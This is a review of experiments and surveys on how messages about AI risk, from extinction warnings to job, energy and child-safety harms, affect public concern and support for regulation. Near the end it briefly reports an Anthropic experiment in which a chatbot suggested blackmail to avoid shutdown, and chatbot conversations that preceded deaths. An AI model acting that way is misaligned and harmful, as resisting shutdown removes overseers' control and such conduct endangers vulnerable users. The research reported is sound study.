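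Robertson and colleagues come closest to comparing topics. They used software to sort the Upworthy headlines into groups, and found that stories about entertainment, LGBT issues and individual people got more clicks, while stories about government and the economy got fewer. This gives the popular claim some support, if individual people count as specific and government as general. But none of the groups was about a danger, specific or broad, and Upworthy did not assign topics at random. The groups were also rough. Volunteers matched headlines to the right group 51% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

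Audience figures from a newsroom, video channel or research institute would reflect more than interest in the topic, as is usual with field data. A channel's video about a voice-cloning scam might get more views than its video about the future of civilisation only because it came out in the week of a famous fraud, or because the platform recommended it more.

To test fairly whether specific topics draw more engagement than general ones, an organisation could write many pairs of stories, one specific and one general, of similar length and quality. It could then send each story to a random half of its mailing list and count how many people open it. The headline studies did nothing like this, so the popular claim that specific topics draw more engagement rests on indirect evidence.

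### News that reports solutions

Publishers have tested actionability more directly through solutions journalism, which reports responses to a problem as well as the problem itself. The Solutions Journalism Network, an American organisation that promotes the practice, helped run or fund several of the best-known studies.

Between March 2015 and January 2016, *The Huffington Post* tested 50 pairs of headlines for the Center for Media Engagement, a research group at the University of Texas. Both headlines in a pair led to the same article, but only one mentioned a solution. The solutions headline won 28 times, lost 20 times and tied twice. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The researchers, Alex Curry and Natalie Jomini Stroud, also analysed individual visitors' clicks and found a modest advantage for solutions headlines, but they had to assume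 how many people had seen each headline.

In a separate survey of 1,034 adults, researchers varied one phrase of a headline at a time. Adding the word "you" or an offer such as "Here's How to Help" made no difference to how many people chose a headline. In one of two comparisons, people preferred a headline about "One Country's" solution to the same headline about "Argentina's", which fits the findings on curiosity. The Solutions Journalism Network paid for part of this work.

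Other experiments looked at what happens after people open an article. In 2014 Curry and Keith Hammonds published one through the Center for Media Engagement, in partnership with the Network. Hammonds was then the Network's chief operating officer, according to Nieman Lab's *Readers like stories about problems more when they also include possible solutions* (2014). Participants read about traumatised children in American schools, homelessness, or a lack of clothing among poor people in India. Half of the articles included an extra passage on a possible response. People who read those versions felt more optimistic and better informed, and said they were more likely to share the article, donate and get involved.

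Most of these differences depended on excluding some participants. Curry and Hammonds asked participants whether the article had reported a solution and dropped those who answered wrongly, nearly half of the 1,500. Readers of the solutions versions were more likely to answer correctly, so the 755 people who remained no longer formed randomly assigned groups. When the researchers included everyone, only three effects remained. Readers of the solutions versions still felt that they had learned something, felt inspired or optimistic, and believed that effective ways to address the problem exist. The effects on donating and getting involved disappeared.

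The Center for Media Engagement followed with a second study in 2016, this time with the Network's funding. Curry, Stroud and Shannon McGregor tested two versions of an article about the working poor on 834 adults, and then on visitors to the website of the *Deseret News*, a newspaper in Utah. A second field test used an article about unemployed veterans. People spent 9% to 25% longer on the solutions versions, but they were also about 15 percentage points more likely to leave the site without opening another page. They may have left to look for organisations that help, or because they had read enough. The numbers of comments and shares did not differ noticeably.

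The field tests had serious technical problems. In the first, 976 people saw the solutions version and 563 saw the other, although random assignment should have produced similar numbers. In the second, the two versions also had different headlines and photographs.

In an experiment Karen McIntyre published in 2019, reading about an effective solution made people feel less negative and gave them a better opinion of the article, but did not change what they intended to do or what they did. The table compares the three experiments on articles.

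| Study | Mood | Time on page | Intention to help | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and Hammonds (2014) | Better | Not reported | Stronger, but only with nearly half the sample removed | Not measured |
| Center for Media Engagement (2016) | Better | 9% to 25% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference in comments or shares |
| McIntyre (2019) | Better | Not reported | No effect | No effect |

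The 2016 reports disclosed disappointing results despite the Network's support. The earlier study's claims about intentions deserve less trust because of the missing participants and because the later experiment did not reproduce them.

Reviews of the wider literature reach similar conclusions. McIntyre and Lough (2023), in *Evaluating the effects of solutions and constructive journalism*, examined 22 experiments and found a clear effect only on emotion. Herrera-Damas and Requejo-Alemán (2026), in *Scaling solutions journalism*, covered 41 studies and found consistent improvements in mood and in people's belief that action can work, but uneven effects on behaviour. Definitions may explain part of the inconsistency. *The effects of constructive journalism* (November 2025) argues that researchers define the practice so vaguely that different experiments test different things.

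Stories about collective solutions may do better on issues that need political action. In *Solutions Journalism Stories Boosts Pro-Environmental Behavioral Intentions*, Maduneme and Segrè Cohen found that such climate stories increased readers' confidence in acting together and their willingness to act. They measured intentions, but their result is consistent with the large American climate experiment, in which accounts of successful campaigns increased advocacy.

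In *Motivating news audiences* (2017), McIntyre and Sobel tested shocking stories and solutions stories about sex trafficking, and neither increased readers' empathy, understanding of the issue or desire to share the story.

### What clicks leave out

A public-interest organisation usually wants people to understand or do something, and clicks are a poor measure of both. At Upworthy's average click-through rate, 9,861 of every 10,000 people who saw a headline did not open the story, so the headline was all they saw of it.

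Serra-Garcia (2025), in *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, gave some freelance writers an incentive to attract attention to scientific findings, then showed the writers' summaries to readers. According to UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, the writers produced nearly 600 summaries and more than 3,700 people took part. Writers with the incentive made no more factual errors than the others, but they left out more information, especially about how the research was done. Their summaries led more readers to ask for further information, and those who were interested learned more. The majority, who did not ask, knew less and held more biased beliefs as a result.

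Among the most concrete headlines, the vaguer version gained about 11 readers per 10,000 views. An institute might still prefer the more concrete headline if the 9,900 or so people who didn't click learned less about the danger from the vaguer one. A news site that sells advertising would probably choose the vaguer one for its extra clicks.

Clicks also reflect one audience at one time. Upworthy's staff believed that their visitors changed from day to day, because a popular article about a celebrity could bring in many of that celebrity's fans, who were then included in whatever test was running. Click-through rates fell over the life of the archive, perhaps because readers tired of the style. In 2016 Facebook, which had sent Upworthy much of its audience, changed its recommendations to show fewer headlines in that style. An organisation that had built its communication around such headlines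 would have needed a new approach.

None of the headline tests measured whether readers went on to sign a petition, donate or write to anyone. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suggest studying how clicks relate to donations and petitions. An organisation could test this itself by adding the same request to every version of a message and counting how many people act on it.

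## Randomised experiments on AI-risk messages

Headline tests measure what people open, not how a warning about one danger affects their views of other dangers. That effect became disputed when politicians began to discuss extinction from AI. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers such critics. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, civil society groups asked governments to put well-established harms first. Their statement, published in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, gives examples such as software that influences workers' pay or decides who receives social benefits.

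Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to unwelcome science by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks.

These critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present-day AI harms, meaning those that people already face or expect soon. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

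### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three of the groups saw five headlines, each with a short lead text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

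| Study | Date and participants | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | Capability: how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome |
| 2 | May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened |
| 3 | June 2024, 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Hoes and Gilardi changed the questions because they realised that their first question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter.

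The next table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because testing many hypotheses makes it more likely that some results will appear significant by chance.

| Rating | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
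| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.05 |
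| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm were also positive, whereas distraction would have made them negative. The exception was the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. Study 3 did not reproduce this fall, and it is the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one per category.

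The unadjusted p-values in Study 3 imply margins of error of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 points on the ten-point ratings of immediate harm. At the usual confidence level, the data therefore rule out any fall of more than about 0.2 points. A smaller fall is still possible, since a result that could be due to chance doesn't prove that there was no effect.

Present-day harms also remained the greater worry in every group, including the one that had just read about existential threats. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could end humanity. This may be another case of scope neglect, or the ten-point scale may have left too little room to rate existential harms above other serious ones.

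Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks. But participants rated how likely and how serious the outcomes were, not how worried they felt, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still worry about it more than about biased software. The ratings also date from 2024, before public worry about extinction rose.

This offers some reassurance to organisations that warn of extinction, since their warnings probably don't make individuals care less about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate should not be "either-or".

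### What five headlines can't show

Much of the critics' argument is about institutions, which have to choose between issues even if readers don't. A foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both preventing extinction and auditing welfare software. Newspapers and legislative committees can also take up only a limited number of issues, as Hilgartner and Bosk pointed out. An experiment on individual readers can't show how editors, funders and legislators divide their attention and money.

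Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks neither has happened. He believes that AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's reading, and records of news coverage and legislation can test it better than a survey can.

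Headlines also give only brief exposure to the message, and longer exposure might have a larger effect on concern about both extinction and other issues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this by surveying an audience before and after a book talk on the subject at Harvard University in March 2026. But the survey had no control group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to resemble the public. Some may also change their answers because they can guess what the organisers expect.

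The distraction hypothesis could also hold in reverse. Warnings about chatbots and bias might make people think less about extinction, as Tversky and Kahneman's ideas about availability suggest. This possibility matters to any organisation that considers leading with a narrower harm, but Hoes and Gilardi set out to test only whether warnings about extinction distract people from such harms.

### Fear and hope about the same catastrophe

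People can rate a risk highly without supporting a law to address it. An earlier experiment went beyond risk ratings and asked people what they wanted done after reading about catastrophe from AI. A researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna ran it for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. It reused questions from 2023 polls and probably dates from that summer, so its participants had heard much less about AI than people have now.

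Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they escaped human control. The fear version described only the risks. The hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

The fear version raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed version and then the hope version. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, the fear version cut the share of people who chose "extremely low" to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who chose "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. Readers also found it less credible than the other versions, which reduced its effect.

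Policy support followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support, compared with the control group, for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest for the hope version, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. The fear version had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

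People who read the fear or hope version were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start a conversation about the risks. These effects were fairly small and concern only intentions.

The results contradict the claim that talk of existential risk doesn't work at all. Every article was about a very broad danger, and each increased support for regulation compared with reading nothing. The results don't show whether an article about a narrower danger would have increased support more.

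Johanna also found that people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and suggests this partly explains the hope version's high average. This fits the research on fear appeals, in which messages work better when they include a statement about efficacy. However, she did not assign people at random to believe that regulation works, and people who already like regulation may expect it to succeed. She also used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the texts could explain the results. She describes the work as "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

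### A politician's speech about jobs

Two larger experiments covered narrower topics. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) studied messages about AI, automation and work. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

Some participants read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. A control group read no statement.

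In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
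| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

The pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share of respondents who wanted intervention from 64% to about 71%, a substantial effect for three paragraphs of text. But it did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and it did little to increase support for particular policies. Support for redistribution, education and regulation of large technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the warning itself can't explain the increase.

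About 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website Change.org, where Battiston and colleagues had posted the petitions. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether any statement affected real signing. The gap between intention and action is a reason to distrust studies that measure only intentions.

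The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. This survey was only a quarter the size of the first, so it could have missed a small remaining effect, and in the meantime Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed. Still, if a campaign relies on a single message, most of its effect is likely to disappear.

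The results don't seem to be explained by how close and personal a subject jobs are supposed to be. None of the statements made participants think they were more likely to lose their own jobs, and if anything they became slightly more optimistic about their prospects. Battiston and colleagues think participants were responding to what AI would do to society. If so, the pessimistic statement worked much like a warning about a broad challenge, although its subject was narrower. The statement also came with a promise of action, so it differed from the control condition in more than its subject.

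### Electricity use and the spread of pessimism

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts about AI and energy, two positive and two negative. Each text had one version that cited a scientist's work and another that cited a news article, but the source made little difference.

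The positive texts reported an estimate that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments added efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative texts reported that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as Ireland uses. They warned that AI servers could eventually need as much electricity as the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden.

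Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the control group's average and how much each kind of text changed it.

| Question | Control group | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effect on the environment be good? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | Not given | +15.4 | −6.3 |

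The negative texts changed people's beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as their support for regulation. Climate researchers found a similar gap when they told people about the scientific consensus. The effect on regulation is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test because they had predicted the effect's direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The control group already leaned clearly towards stricter rules, which may have left fewer people to persuade.

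The positive texts had a larger effect on views about subsidies, probably because they described the technology that would be subsidised, whereas the negative texts were about AI in general. This suggests that a message changes policy views more when it describes what the policy would affect, whether or not its subject is narrow. A text on electricity use may therefore do little to build support for a law that requires safety tests of powerful models.

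However, people who read the negative texts also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. A warning about electricity apparently made some people think worse of AI as a whole. This is the best randomised evidence here that hearing about a narrow harm can make people worry more broadly, and it counts somewhat against the mirror image of the distraction hypothesis. But the question was about AI's overall effect on humanity, and more pessimistic answers don't necessarily mean that people thought extinction more likely or wanted a law to prevent it.

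### Extinction beside other harms

A British trial from March 2026 comes closest to a direct comparison. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, preregistered it and recruited 3,467 adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, participants spent time reading about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. The post gives these scores on the trial's index:

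| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last, as it did when Trippenbach and colleagues had people rank messages. Because two different methods produced this result, it is more likely that extinction is a weak opening for most people. The two studies' results differ on the narrower harms, since jobs and children came top in the earlier one.

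The size of the gap is harder to judge. The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative, with the best performer set to 100. If the worst performer was set near zero, a score of 14 could represent almost as much willingness to act as a score of 100. For example, if 30% of readers of the environmental message and 25% of readers of the extinction message were willing to act, an index that stretches the range between the best and worst harms would make that five-point difference look much larger.

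More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence than a stated intention. But the post gives only the combined figure, so we can't tell which harm led to the most signatures. Chance might also hide or create differences between harms. Social Change Lab's earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, planned eight conditions. If the British trial also used eight, each had about 430 people, and a difference in signature rates of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

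The post also compares behaviour outside the trial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is suggestive, but signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The petition also concerned a nearby project that local officials could stop, so its narrower scope may not be the reason it succeeded.

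### The comparison still to make

Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence for leading with a narrower harm if the aim is to make the average person willing to act. They are much weaker evidence for dropping mentions of extinction altogether, since articles about it increased support for regulation and headlines about it did not reduce concern for other harms. They are also little help to a group that wants one particular law, because the jobs and energy messages had small or scattered effects on support for specific policies.

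None of these experiments separates the effect of a threat's scope from the effects of how close it is and whether readers can act on it. A trial could do this with a control group and four messages of equal length. Two would describe a chatbot that harms a child and two would describe extinction, with the same timeframe for both dangers. One message in each pair would end by asking readers to write to a legislator in support of a law requiring safety tests before companies release new models. The researchers would check that readers thought the law relevant to both dangers, then count the letters and ask about policy again two months later.

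If the request mattered more than the subject, organisations could keep warning about extinction. If the message about the child did better both with and without the request, that would be the first direct experimental support for the advice to keep messages about AI narrow.

Such a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 10% of one group wrote a letter and 12% of another did. The four messages alone would require more than 15,000 people, over four times as many as Social Change Lab recruited. An organisation with a big mailing list could reach that number without paying participants, though its subscribers would already care more about AI than most people do.

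## Preference tests and focus groups on AI-risk messages

An experiment that gives each person a single message needs thousands of participants. A preference test needs far fewer because each person compares many messages, and a focus group can have as few as a dozen people. Preference tests and focus groups show people's opinions of a message, which don't always match its effect on them. Much of the current advice against leading with the risk of extinction from AI comes from one preference test.

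### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test online with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote to make the sample resemble the country.

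Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

The three messages about children all scored about equally well, but scores for the mental health messages varied. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" scored very badly. Without it, the mental health average would have been about zero, the middle of the scale. One poor message can therefore greatly lower a theme's average, and the three messages about extinction are a small sample of what a campaigner could write on the subject.

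Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The summary's claim has been repeated elsewhere, for example in *Messages, frames and messengers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a communications practitioner who proposes a new organisation to test AI messages and train people to deliver them.

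The ranking doesn't closely follow how broad or specific each threat is, although it is often cited as evidence for specific threats. AI's effect on employment, a very broad subject with many causes and potentially billions of victims, scored far higher than chatbots that damage someone's mental health, a much narrower problem that people already encounter. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic danger, scored higher than both inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to worries about global security at the time. The two highest-scoring themes are probably better described as things that most people already care about.

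Caring about a theme may not lead to political action either. Focus group participants cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw threats to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This fits the experiment on a politician's speech, in which a pessimistic statement about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

All four authors work in advocacy or communications. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The other two work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four consider the danger real and say early warnings moved them, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they have a strategy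 to promote, and the paper presents the test as validation of it.

### How the scoring works

The test used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). For each question, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. Each person answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18).

Across 1,063 people, each message therefore appeared about 3,540 times. A simple way to score it is:

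score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 700 times, it would score (1,200 − 700) / 3,540, or about 0.14. A message that people rejected more often than they chose would have a negative score. Analysts often fit a statistical model to the same choices instead of using this formula.

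Few people could rank 18 messages, but picking the best and worst of four is easy, and repeating that choice gives a detailed ranking from a modest sample.

However, each question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Some will be negative even if every message would persuade people. The table shows the share of people in two invented populations who would sign a petition after seeing one message, or none.

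| Message | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs | 30% | 12% |
| Children | 29% | 11% |
| Extinction | 28% | 4% |

A MaxDiff test could give the same scores in populations A and B, even though the extinction message almost triples the number of signatures in A and drives people away in B. This could happen if people in both populations preferred the jobs message to the children message, and the children message to the extinction message. MaxDiff measures how consistently people prefer one message to another, so a slight preference that everyone shares produces a larger gap in scores than a strong preference that only half of them hold.

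A message that ranks near the bottom can therefore still work. In the Oxford dissertation experiment, articles about catastrophe from AI increased support for regulation compared with no article. In a pilot study that Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot is weak evidence on its own because it had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed.

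Asking people whether they agree with a statement shows how many accept it, which a MaxDiff test cannot do. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports such a test of public figures' statements on AI. Only 32% of American voters agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement made a very broad accusation, that AI was helping to install "a rich and powerful elite" and undermining America. Agreeing with a statement does not mean that voters will act on it.

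Average scores also hide strong minority preferences. If 3% of people found the extinction message far more compelling than any other and everyone else ranked it last, it would have the lowest average score. Yet 3% of American adults is about eight million people, far more than any AI campaign has mobilised. A group that needs a majority at an election should care about the average, but one that needs a few thousand committed letter writers might do better to look for the small minority who respond strongly.

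Trippenbach and colleagues do look for receptive minorities, but by a different route. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The researchers condensed the answers to fifteen questions about attitudes into a few underlying dimensions, then used software to sort people into twenty segments. They recommend two of these as the easiest to mobilise:

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI eagerly and often join protests. They are twice as likely as average to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
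- "World Guardians", about 31 million people, vote, sign petitions and worry more about society than about their own jobs. In this group 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, and 57% worry about AI decisions in warfare.

The World Guardians seem like people who might listen to a warning about humanity as a whole. But the message test used a separate sample of Americans, so it doesn't show which of the 18 messages the World Guardians would prefer.

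### The three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect warnings about extinction to fail. They call this part of their argument "inferential" because nobody has shown experimentally that these effects operate in messages about AI. The preference test doesn't provide that evidence, since it recorded what people chose but not why.

They first argue that people push away reminders of death. They cite terror management theory, but a large replication did not reproduce its basic finding. They name "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the kind of phrase people are likely to dismiss once their initial interest passes.

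The second proposed barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 8 times as great after one year and 64 times after two. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months would predict 4 times and 7 times. Researchers have found this error even in highly educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feel unrealistic.

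This could well explain why people doubt that superintelligence is near. It explains the test results less convincingly, because a forecast that AI will soon take most office jobs also relies on rapid growth, and jobs came top. A writer can also say that AI might kill everyone without mentioning growth rates.

The last barrier concerns the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Nobody can connect an AI takeover with their own experience. But the effect is a finding about memory, and Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to engagement and political action. The climate experiments suggest that a personal connection matters but that people can feel one to a broad danger, as when Americans imagined themselves in a bad future.

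The argument has also changed as people repeat it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits Trippenbach and colleagues with a third barrier different from the one in their paper, that stories need a hero, a victim and someone to rescue, and extinction leaves nobody to fill those roles. This may be true, but their test provides no evidence for it.

### Searches, views and the date of the test

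Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to look at worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and company heads. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, peaking after news of three deaths that followed conversations with chatbots: a man in Belgium, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they also rose with the news about Raine.

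This contrast is the paper's best evidence that a specific harm can draw attention to rules for AI, but it has several weaknesses. Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match instead of giving the number of searches, so one large peak can make other terms look negligible. People who hear a warning about extinction may search for the speaker's name or the title of a book. Officials were also reacting to chatbot harms at the time, which may have prompted some of the searches about regulation.

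The comparison also mixes topic with type of news. A child's death is an event, followed by grieving parents, a lawsuit and weeks of coverage, while a statement signed by scientists is only a warning. A fairer comparison would need an event that made loss of control over AI look real, and nothing on that scale had happened before October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the search data as illustrative and note that searches may not predict lasting mobilisation.

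According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. When the group paid established YouTube creators, one collaboration reached 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* reached 1.8 million. Most of this difference must come from the creators' existing audiences. The figures show that a well-known host can get large numbers of people to start watching a video on AI danger, but not that extinction is an attractive topic.

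Drew Spartz, a YouTube creator, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had initially flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, citing another detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. This is an anecdote about one title, and YouTube's recommendations may have changed at the same time, but it illustrates how much one word can affect a video's reach when the subject stays the same.

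The date of the preference test matters because its authors link several scores to the news. They think inflation and the cost of living helped the messages about jobs. The test also took place before public worry about AI-caused extinction rose in 2026. The ranking may have changed since, but extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's British trial in March 2026. For an organisation choosing an opening line, extinction's low ranking looks fairly reliable up to that spring but uncertain afterwards.

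### What to call the cause

An organisation also has to choose a name for what it works on, and the name can be broad even if each message is narrow. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others, have long argued about how broad the name should be. Some prefer general labels such as "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Others prefer to mention only particular risks. Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, a funding proposal, notes that this debate relied largely on speculation.

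Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the proposal, reported three surveys in 2024. In the one that compared general ideas with particular causes, about 1,200 British adults rated how much they liked each item on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw each item's name and a short description. The last column shows the estimated share of people who would rate AI safety above the other item, where 50% would mean no difference.

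| Item | Average rating | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness did about as well as the top two. Effective altruism and climate change action were close to effective giving (using evidence to choose charities).

One of the researchers wrote that there was no clear difference between specific causes and broader concepts, correcting an automatic summary of the results that claimed people generally preferred specific causes. AI safety and pandemic preparedness beat most of the general labels, but people liked the very broad label "global catastrophic risk reduction" as much as those two. Climate change action is a specific cause, and it did no better than effective altruism.

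The broad label did even better when Rethink Priorities asked which item people would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness did poorly, perhaps because people felt after COVID-19 that they knew enough about it. This is encouraging for a foresight organisation that hopes to attract readers, although people who say they want to learn more may not go on to read anything.

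Why did people like one broad idea and not another? Rethink Priorities suggests several explanations:

- "Longtermism" is less clear than "global catastrophic risk reduction", and the "-ism" may make it sound like an ideology.
- The description of longtermism was abstract, while the other listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technology.
- Longtermism was explicitly about effects that might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Preventing a catastrophe also helps people alive now.

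The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. An effect of the list of threats would fit the evidence from support theory and the insurance experiments, where naming plausible causes led people to give a broad risk more weight. The dates suggest that extreme distance in time may put people off even if breadth does not.

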